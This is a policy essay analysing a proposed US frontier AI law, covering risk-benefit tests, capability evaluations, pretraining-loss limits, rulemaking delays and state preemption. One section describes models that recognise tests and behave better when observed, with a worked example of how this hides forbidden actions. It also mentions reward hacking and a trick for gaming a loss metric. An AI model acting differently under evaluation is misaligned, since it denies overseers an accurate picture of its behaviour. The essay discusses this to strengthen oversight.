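Test results often fall close to a safety threshold. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had small groups of people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution.

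A legislature could make that response compulsory by requiring developers to treat a model as dangerous until they have good evidence that it isn't. This would also reward better testing, since a developer that could rule out the capability would avoid the safeguards. However, some harmless models would carry restrictions they didn't need, and biologists would have more of their legitimate questions refused. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a harm as large as a pandemic, but the opposite default might be better for a capability that could do much less damage.

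Under either default, the law depends on the tests. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that commitments of this kind rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill the role people expected of them.

### Weighing benefits against risks

The FRONTIER Act sets neither a maximum probability nor a list of capabilities. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The natural way to apply this is to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do and compare the result with the expected benefits. For a model with $20 billion in benefits that might cause $1 trillion in harm, the results would be:

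| Chance of the $1 trillion harm | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | Passes |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | Passes |
| 2% | $20 billion | Breaks even |
| 3% | $30 billion | Fails |
| 10% | $100 billion | Fails |

The test works well if the assessor knows the chance to within about a factor of two and it isn't close to 2%. But informed people disagree about AI risk by much more than that. If credible estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, the expected cost runs from $0.1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide a range for the test to give a clear answer.

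An assessor must combine the estimates to reach a decision, and the method can determine whether the model passes. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 10% is about 5%, which makes the expected cost $50 billion, so the model fails. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use for estimates that differ by large multiples, is about 0.3%, which makes the expected cost about $3 billion, so the model passes. If both estimates are equally believable, the ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected harm. The bill does not specify a method. Organisations that want a licence to verify models would propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods for the Under Secretary to approve. A model could therefore pass with one verifier and fail with another unless the Under Secretary required all verifiers to treat uncertainty the same way.

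The test also allows more danger as models become more useful. A model with $500 billion in benefits could pass even if it had a 49% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Few voters would accept that, especially since many of the people at risk would benefit little. A maximum probability of harm avoids this problem because it stays the same however profitable the model is.

The test also doesn't require cheap precautions once a model has passed. At a 0.1% risk, the model in the table has an expected cost of $1 billion and passes easily. A safeguard that cost $10 million and halved the risk would prevent $500 million in expected harm, but the developer could leave it out.

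British safety law deals with both problems. Employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so they can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, also treats some risks as unacceptable in almost any circumstances. In 2001 it suggested a limit for members of the public of about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Congress could likewise add to the definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" a maximum risk that no benefit can justify and a duty to take any precaution that clearly costs less than the harm it prevents. An assessor can often judge whether a precaution is worth taking without knowing the total risk precisely. If the chance of disaster were only 0.01%, halving it would still save an expected $50 million, five times the cost of the $10 million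 safeguard.

Weighing the risks against the benefits also requires a dollar value for preventing a death. US transport officials use about $13 million when they assess new rules. At that value, an attack that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion, and a 0.16% chance of such an attack would outweigh the $20 billion in benefits.

The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives text also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model", which could decide close cases. A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a competitor's chatbot, so developers can't use one another's dangerous models as an excuse. There is no matching rule for benefits, so a developer could claim the full value of a new model even if customers could get nearly all of it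 from one already on sale.

### What capability tests show and miss

Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that breaks into a practice network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may have been given too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. Yet to justify releasing a model, a developer usually has to show what it cannot do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that leading developers defend their releases partly by citing upper limits on risk, and that few tests are still hard enough to establish those limits.

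METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has run into this problem with its best-known measure. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the model could already do nearly all the tasks, and that nobody had timed a human on many of the longest ones.

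An interval that wide is a serious problem for a law with a capability threshold. If a law required extra safeguards above 40 hours, the test could not show whether the model needed them. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom. In METR's original figures, task lengths doubled about every four months, and at that pace a 12-fold increase takes over 14 months.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. The resulting report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and had little success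 at designing new AI evaluations for METR's researchers.

Good tests are easiest to write where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where this is possible, and cautioned that it may not extend to other work. A law that relied on such tests could overstate what a model can do in a biology laboratory, where success is slow to confirm, or miss a sudden improvement there.

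Trials with people measure the real danger more directly, but they need to be large. If a model doubled novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A trial with 20 people in each group would probably miss the change, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the model gives no help. A standard should therefore specify the smallest effect a trial must be able to detect, so that a developer can't pass by running a small trial.

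Testing how a model will behave is even harder than testing what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the written reasoning of recent frontier models often addresses whether they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will look too good. For example, a model might take a forbidden action in 5% of real situations but in only 0.5% of the tests it detects. If it detects nine tests out of ten, testers will observe a rate of about 0.95%, less than a fifth of the true rate.

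Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or watch how the model behaves in ordinary use. They can also examine its internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test, although these methods are still immature. Until they improve, a regulator should give good behaviour in tests less weight than evidence that the developer's controls would work even if the model misbehaved.

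### Dangers without an accepted measure

Some dangers don't yet have a test that most experts accept. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law that would require developers to evaluate their models for severe risks, including loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, where AI systems speed up the development of better AI. Fatima Faisal Khan reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan objected that loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no accepted measure, although both are central to the plan, and that even tests for cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed methods. In Khan's view, a duty to monitor something the field cannot define will not bind anyone until a measure exists.

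OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measures with the developers. Khan notes that the companies would then help design the tests used to judge them. The government could instead obtain access to the models, hire its own experts and develop the tests itself, which would be slower but more independent. As a compromise, CAISI could draft the tests with technical help from developers and put them through notice and comment, so that outsiders could object if a test looked too easy. CAISI could leave the secret questions out of the published proposal.

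Khan also worries about timing, because the blueprint covers several years of work in single sentences. Like the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, the blueprint could displace state laws before their federal replacements were ready. The Act would also give the Under Secretary only 180 days to set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments. Those assessments must cover the risk of a model "evading control of such developer", but the Act doesn't mention AI-driven research as a separate risk, so a verifier would have to consider such research only if it made one of the listed disasters more likely.

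METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's central estimate that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

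A legal limit of twice the earlier rate would be useless with a range like that. But Khan's objection is much weaker against a duty to report. A rough estimate that AI has doubled the pace of research at a major developer is valuable to a government even if it can't support a fine. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees the actions of AI agents, and how it divides its computing power between uses. The paper gives the company's own figures for each. Congress could require all large developers to report these measures now, and set limits on them only after the definitions have settled.

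### Pretraining loss as a limit

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that developers already use, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 90% would have a loss of 0.11. Researchers also call this log-perplexity.

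In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve, and developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

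Loss is an unusual test for a capability threshold, but it has some advantages. It keeps falling as models improve, whereas a fixed set of tasks becomes too easy. It also reflects better training methods, which a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists Pachocki's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

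OpenAI could reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the recent one, so a limit at 0.70 would have to be introduced quickly to have any effect.

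Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have done little to slow progress in those years, which came mostly from later stages of training.

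A limit could also make this worse, because developers that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries about reinforcement learning because it brings its own alignment problems. A model that learns by earning rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers didn't want.

Developers could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. A developer could do this less obviously by training a model to give a one-in-a-billion chance to some symbol that makes up 1% of the test text. Each appearance of the symbol would add about 20.7 to the total loss, raising the average by roughly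 0.2. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then score about 0.90, close to GPT-4's score. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would catch the crude tricks by reading the training code and data, but that it may sometimes be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

The problem of comparing developers is easier to solve. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and a model that uses fewer, longer tokens has a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well. For example, if one company's model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.8 per token, an equally good model that divides it into 800 tokens would have a loss of 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference. The companies would also need to use the same test text, whereas OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own code. Larsen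 and colleagues think a third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily.

A limit on finished models would not stop developers from discovering better training methods and saving them for later. Six months of research at OpenAI's recent pace would be equivalent to a fall of about 0.08, more than the 0.06 between 0.76 and 0.70. Capabilities could then jump when the limit loosened, if a company broke it, or if a thief stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a delay is worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good. They would prefer to limit research on training methods too, but that would be much harder to define and enforce.

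For now, loss would be more useful for deciding when to examine a model closely than for deciding whether a developer may build it. A law could require developers to report their loss on a private dataset maintained by CAISI, along with Anthropic's three measures and the results of capability tests. It could also require a full safety review if any of these changed sharply. A developer would then gain little by shifting its effort to reinforcement learning, since a jump in capability test results would trigger the same review.

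## Getting a standard adopted

Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, developers would not know exactly what their safety frameworks had to contain until the Commerce Department wrote the rules. Section 3(a) of the July bill requires the department to use notice and comment. Much of the work comes before the agency publishes anything, and a rule can fail at any stage.

### From evidence to a final rule

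An agency begins by gathering evidence that a danger exists and that companies can reduce it. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how hard this is for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety standards for American workplaces. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not determined that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit. OSHA now generally quantifies the risk before it issues a health standard. Its staff also visit worksites, with the employer's permission, to find out whether each affected industry could install and afford the necessary equipment. Surveying an industry takes at least a year because the White House has to approve the survey.

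An AI regulator would need to study only a few companies but would depend on them for most of its evidence. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives licensed verifiers access to the largest developers' systems and staff. The Under Secretary would get reports and supporting documents but no right to test the models. Most of those documents would arrive only after the first rules were due.

The agency then drafts the rule and estimates its costs and benefits. The benefits of preventing a catastrophe are very uncertain, so an agency may instead calculate how much good the rule would have to do to justify its cost, as the Department of Homeland Security has done for rules against terrorism. Suppose a rule would cost developers $400 million a year, and the disaster it is meant to prevent would do $1 trillion of harm. The rule would justify its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster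 by at least 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. The agency would have to explain why it expected a reduction at least that large.

The draft next goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews significant rules. The office can take up to 90 days before the agency publishes a proposal, and up to 90 more before the final rule (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). It can also send a rule back or hold on to it. In February 2011 OSHA submitted a proposal on silica, a dust that scars the lungs, and the office held it for two and a half years.

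Delays that long don't seem to be typical. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no relationship between White House review and how long the rules took. But a president who dislikes a rule can use the review to block it, and President Trump has tightened this control. A January 2025 order required agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, with an exception for national security. Another order the next month extended White House review to independent commissions, so making an AI regulator independent would not by itself exempt its rules from review.

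If the White House clears the proposal, the agency publishes it and usually gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment, though Mark and Scher note that a complex rule may need 180. The agency must answer every comment that raises a material point, which has become a large job. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) found that the average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words before the mid-1970s to 4,014 words afterwards. A 1959 rule dealt with the public's views in one sentence, while a 1986 rule on signs and structures in the park opposite the White House took nearly 6,000 words to summarise and answer the comments. A frontier developer with good lawyers could submit hundreds of pages on the flaws in a single proposed test.

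The agency can change the rule in response to comments, but the final version has to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. If the public had no fair warning of a change, the agency must propose it and take comments again. This is awkward for AI, because during the comment period a new model might reveal a danger that the proposal didn't mention. An agency can protect itself by describing several options in the proposal and asking for comments on all of them.

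Congress can still cancel a final rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. OSHA lost its ergonomics rule this way in 2001, after spending most of the 1990s working on how to prevent injuries from lifting and repetitive work. To finish the rule within a year of proposing it, the agency used nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office, half of its economists and seven or eight lawyers. Officials told GAO that a new standard typically has a team of five. OSHA may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorises it.

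### What courts look for

Anyone harmed by a final rule can usually ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious". The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned NHTSA's long-delayed rule on airbags and other automatic restraints. NHTSA repealed the rule in 1981 because manufacturers planned to comply mostly by installing automatic seat belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court thought this might justify rejecting detachable belts, but it found the repeal arbitrary and capricious because NHTSA had never considered requiring airbags instead.

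As Mark and Scher summarise the test, an agency fails if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or makes a decision too implausible to be a product of expertise. Judges are not supposed to ask whether they would have chosen the same rule.

Suppose the Commerce Department prohibited the release of any model that scored above 20% on a certain biology test. A developer challenging the rule in court would ask why the limit was 20% and not 30%, whether the test predicts real danger, and why the agency had rejected trials with novices, which measure that danger more directly. The agency could win even if experts disagreed about all three points, as long as it had considered them and explained its choice. It would probably lose if it had copied the figure from one company's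 framework without saying why.

An agency may be able to defend a safety standard in court even when the science is unsettled. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and it upheld a contested assumption about the safety of storing nuclear waste. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes, but not on such predictions. Mark and Scher worry more about time, since methods for measuring capability and safety may change while the agency is still collecting evidence to defend them.

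### How long rulemaking takes

GAO examined 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. On average, they took seven years and nine months from the first public step to the final rule. The slowest, on scaffolds at construction sites, took 19 years. The fastest took 15 months and set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk, or that each new limit would reduce the risk as far as feasible.

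After publishing a proposal, OSHA took another 39 months on average to finish the standard. Deadlines set by Congress or a court seem to speed up the process. The nine standards that had one took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 months for the other 49. Some of that difference arose because Congress let OSHA skip steps, such as the comment period, for at least three of the nine.

OSHA is unusually slow to issue standards. It has to show that a standard is feasible in every industry it affects, and courts review its standards more strictly than most agencies' rules. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reported that OSHA takes 50% longer than the EPA and two to five times as long as other federal agencies. By those ratios, the EPA would take about five years to issue a new standard, and the other agencies would take between a year and a half and four years.

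The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that federal rulemaking as a whole had become "ossified" because courts, presidents and Congress had each added demands since the 1970s. He noted that when the Federal Trade Commission began issuing industry-wide rules in 1962, it generally took one to two years to turn a proposal into a final rule. He thought an average rule might take five years by 1992. He also thought agencies were abandoning proposals or avoiding rulemaking altogether.

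Yackee and Yackee tested McGarity's claim with nearly 2,800 proposals that the Interior Department published between 1950 and 1990. The department did slow down, since before 1976 it finished about 90% of its rules within a year of proposing them, but only 65% afterwards. However, fewer than 1% took five years or more. The department also completed nearly the same share of its proposals in both periods (89% and 88%), and it issued over 50% more rules a year in the later one. Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also found little support for the claim.

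The law professor Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected to Yackee and Yackee's data, the period they studied and their yardstick. He suggested asking whether agencies meet the deadlines Congress sets, and said they rarely do. Yackee and Yackee also acknowledge that they timed rules only from the proposal, which leaves out the years of preparation that GAO counted, and that they could not detect rules agencies never dared to propose.

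Both sides may be right about different rules. Many Interior Department rules cover routine matters such as park regulations, and agencies can apparently still issue those quickly. The department's wildlife service finished fewer than 60% of its endangered-species rules within a year, compared with virtually all of its other rules. Endangered-species rules depend on complex science and can be politically charged. A first set of rules for frontier AI would have both features, so the endangered-species figure is a better guide than the average. Even that figure is optimistic, because it also leaves out the time spent on preparation.

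### The FRONTIER Act's calendar

The July text gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of final rules, on safety frameworks, verifiers, and changes to models or frameworks. Suppose the next Congress passed the same text and the president signed it on March 1, 2027:

| Date | What the July text would do |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | States lose power to impose new duties in the areas the Act covers. Emergency orders become available. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. |
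| August 28, 2027 | The three sets of rules are due, and a confidential channel for incident reports must open. |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have registered, published their frameworks and hired an auditor. |
| March 1, 2029 | The very largest developers must have hired a verifier, if the first verifier got its licence a year earlier. |
| September 1, 2029 | Those verifiers' first reports are due. |

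The August deadline looks unrealistic. Two 90-day White House reviews and a 30-day comment period add up to 210 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer comments. The reviews can be shorter, and Mark and Scher argue that Congress implicitly exempts a rule from them when it sets a deadline too short for the normal process. But the bill doesn't mention the reviews, so the White House might disagree. Adding a sentence that exempts the first rules, or limits each review to two weeks, would settle the matter.

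Missing the deadline would stop only part of the Act. Section 4 lists the subjects that a framework must cover, so large developers would have to publish frameworks on March 1, 2028 even if no rules existed, but without any minimum requirements beyond that list. Verifiers could not start, because the Under Secretary cannot license them until there are licensing rules. Delay would therefore do the most damage to the Act's checks on whether a developer's precautions are good enough.

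In the first year, the Act requires a report with each new model but doesn't yet require a framework. The report must describe the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, so a developer without one could publish a report that gave the release date and supported languages but little about risk.

Changes to the coverage thresholds would take even longer because they could not take effect until 180 days after the Under Secretary published the final version. Because thresholds could only rise, the delay would mainly keep some smaller companies under the Act longer than necessary. If Congress also allowed thresholds to fall, the delay would give developers six months to release models before the Act covered them.

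AI companies release models much faster than agencies write rules. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. If the Act had become law on the day of the first release, its rules would have been due on December 6, nearly four weeks after the second. In the time OSHA takes, on average, to turn a proposal into a final rule, a company that released a model every five months would release seven.

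That is a strong reason to keep particular tests and scores out of the first rules. A requirement to test whether a model can help with biological weapons would have worked equally well for both Fable models, but one that named a specific test might have been obsolete before it took effect.

### Staff, pay, computing and access

The July bill creates its regulator in one sentence of the definitions, which requires the Secretary of Commerce to appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill sets up no office for the Under Secretary and authorises no funding or special hiring powers. The Under Secretary could charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given most of the Under Secretary's duties to CAISI, along with $100 million a year for three years and the power to pay technical experts above the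 normal federal scale.

Critics of the July version seem right that a new office makes the 180-day deadline even harder to meet, because the Secretary first has to find an Under Secretary, who then has to hire everyone else. Three teams of OSHA's usual size would require 15 people working only on the first rules. The Under Secretary would also have to license verifiers and review every incident report from a developer. Large developers would send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and disputes over a company's redactions in a published assessment would need an answer within 30 days.

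The people who could do this work well are expensive to hire. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, and frontier developers advertise research jobs that pay far more than that, not counting shares. The earlier draft's pay provision addressed this gap. Without a similar provision, the office would probably rely on staff borrowed from other agencies and experts willing to take a large pay cut.

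CAISI is the obvious place to borrow from, but it is small, and two of its best-known figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, had left by the time the bill appeared. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded computing. The EU's AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025. They included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as engineers, and many worked on matters other than frontier models.

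Testers also need a separate budget for computing, because a test can underestimate an AI agent's abilities if the tester can't afford a long run. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked a proposed rule could give the agency less access while it was still gathering evidence for the rule. A legal right to test covered models would remove that leverage, and it would be most useful if it took effect on the day of enactment.

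Congress has started to address the problem through a separate bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. But Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill.

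Developers could pay instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. For scale, $100 million is only about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. A regulator that depends on fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them, especially when there are only a few of them. Congress can reduce this risk by setting the fees in the statute, so developers can't bargain over them.

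### How the EU drafted its Code

The EU's AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024 and called for a Code of Practice by May 2, 2025. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups joined them. The groups first met on September 30, 2024. The experts published drafts in November, December and March and took comments on each. They published the final Code on July 10, 2025, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply.

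That took a little over nine months, more than one and a half times as long as the FRONTIER Act would allow. The EU's drafters also had an easier task in some respects. Because the Code is voluntary, they did not need to prepare each measure for a court challenge. But they had to deal with far more participants than there are frontier developers, and the AI Office was only a few months old when they started.

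The EU gave companies and officials more time after its rules took effect. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The AI Office could use that year to recruit staff and answer companies' questions before deciding on any fines. The drawback was that a company could ignore its duties during that year without an immediate penalty.

Europe's technical standards for AI have gone much worse. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for most of these uses by up to 16 months, to December 2027, partly because companies would otherwise have to comply without the technical standards.

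These delays concern the uses of AI, not frontier models, but any legislature that wants industry bodies to supply the detail could face similar delays. CEN and CENELEC work by consensus among national delegations, whose members often have other jobs, so a few determined objectors can hold up a text. The Code's drafters consulted many more people but did not need their agreement. When a law cannot operate without a technical standard, delays at the standards body delay the law too. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by having developers explain how they use widely accepted methods, without naming any that must exist first.

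### Shortcuts and their legal risks

An agency can sometimes issue an interim rule, which takes effect at once, and take comments afterwards. Section 3(a) of the FRONTIER Act would allow this in principle, because the procedure it refers to includes an exception for "good cause". Courts read that exception narrowly and have usually held that a tight deadline from Congress is not enough by itself. Mark and Scher suggest that another exception, for military and foreign affairs, might cover some AI rules. The military and foreign affairs exception would fit a rule about protecting model weights from foreign spies better than one about how every large developer manages risk.

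OSHA can issue emergency standards that skip the usual procedure and last six months, but they have often failed in court. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or overturned five at least in part. In 1983 it estimated that an emergency limit on asbestos would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. A court found the projections too uncertain to prove a grave danger over six months, although scientists had known for decades that asbestos kills. OSHA did not try again until the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Supreme Court blocked its rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested. Any estimate of the deaths that an emergency AI rule would prevent in six months would be far more speculative than the one for asbestos.

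The federal regulator of mines has done better with a similar power. GAO found that the regulator had issued five emergency standards since 1987 and that nobody had challenged them in court. Its standards face a more lenient legal test than OSHA's, and it oversees a single industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year. An AI regulator could resemble it because it would have only a handful of frontier developers to get to know, but the July bill provides no inspectors.

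Congress can remove the legal risk of a procedural shortcut by authorising it in the statute. In November 2000 it passed a law on injuries from contaminated needles that specified the changes OSHA had to make to an existing standard and excused OSHA from notice and comment. OSHA published the final rule about ten weeks later. An AI statute could similarly include a few initial requirements, such as a list of dangerous capabilities to test for, which would apply until the agency replaced them through the full procedure.

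Borrowing existing technical standards is another way to start quickly. Congress gave OSHA two years from 1971 to adopt industry's voluntary standards without public comment, and its rules still draw on about 200 of them. But when GAO looked four decades later, most of those had never changed, despite large advances in equipment. An AI statute that used this method should make the borrowed requirements expire after a year or two.

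An agency can also publish guidance on how it interprets the law. It can do this without taking comments, and can change the guidance within days. But it can't penalise a company merely for ignoring guidance, and courts may strike guidance down if officials treat it as binding. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court set aside guidance on monitoring air pollution because the EPA was in effect using it as a rule. Guidance is therefore safest for matters such as the format of an incident report, where developers mostly want to know what officials expect.

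AI could speed up the writing. A model can sort thousands of comments by subject, find the ones that raise new points and draft replies in a day. In early 2026 the US Transportation Department was planning to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. But the 210 days of reviews and comments in the earlier calculation are nearly all waiting time, which faster drafting would not shorten. AI also makes it easy for opponents to submit long, detailed comments.

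Using AI to draft a rule is legally risky because the agency has to give its own reasons. If a model invented a source or misread an important objection and no official noticed, a challenger could argue that the agency had ignored part of the problem. An AI regulator would have the added difficulty that the best drafting tools come from the companies it regulates. It could reduce these risks by publishing which tools it used, recording the human decisions, and not letting a developer's model evaluate comments on a rule that would apply to that developer.

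### Displacing state law before federal rules exist

Late rules do more harm if Congress has already displaced the state laws they are meant to replace, and the July text might do that from the day of enactment. On the calendar above, New York could then not enforce its 72-hour deadline for incident reports after March 1, 2027, but the federal reporting channel might not open until August 28. A developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if it discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If it lost control of a model but there was no such risk, it might have no duty to tell any government for up to six months.

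A company that opposed the federal rules would also benefit from delaying them. Once the Act had displaced state law, the company would face neither state nor federal requirements while comments, reviews and lawsuits held up the new rules. Congress could remove this incentive, without giving anything up, by keeping state law in force until the federal rules took effect. Companies that wanted a single national standard, which are the strongest supporters of preemption, would then have a reason to help the agency finish quickly.

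A time limit on preemption, like the three-year limit in the June discussion draft, doesn't solve the problem. If the first federal rules took as long as OSHA's average from proposal to final rule, states would regain their powers three months before the rules were ready.

Congress used a better arrangement when it revised the law on toxic chemicals in 2016. States may not adopt new restrictions on a chemical while the EPA is formally evaluating its risks, but this pause ends when the EPA finishes or its deadline passes, whichever comes first. Restrictions that states had adopted before April 22, 2016 stay in force. An AI law could work the same way. Existing state duties would continue until their federal replacements took effect, and states could add new ones if the agency missed its deadline. Developers would have to follow several state laws for longer than they would like, but the burden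 is modest while those laws remain so similar.

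## Checking compliance and responding to breaches

A safety standard has little effect if nobody detects violations. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and within weeks a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous". Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on how the framework is read, but neither reading would show whether the model was safe to release.

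### Following a plan and having a good one

An inspector can check whether a developer followed its safety framework, or judge whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework promises that, before each release, the developer will test whether the model helps novices make a biological weapon by comparing 20 people who use the model with 20 who work without it. An auditor checking compliance would pass the developer after confirming that the trial took place, that 40 people took part, and that managers saw the results in time. An expert judging the framework would fail the developer on the same evidence, because such a small trial could easily miss a real danger.

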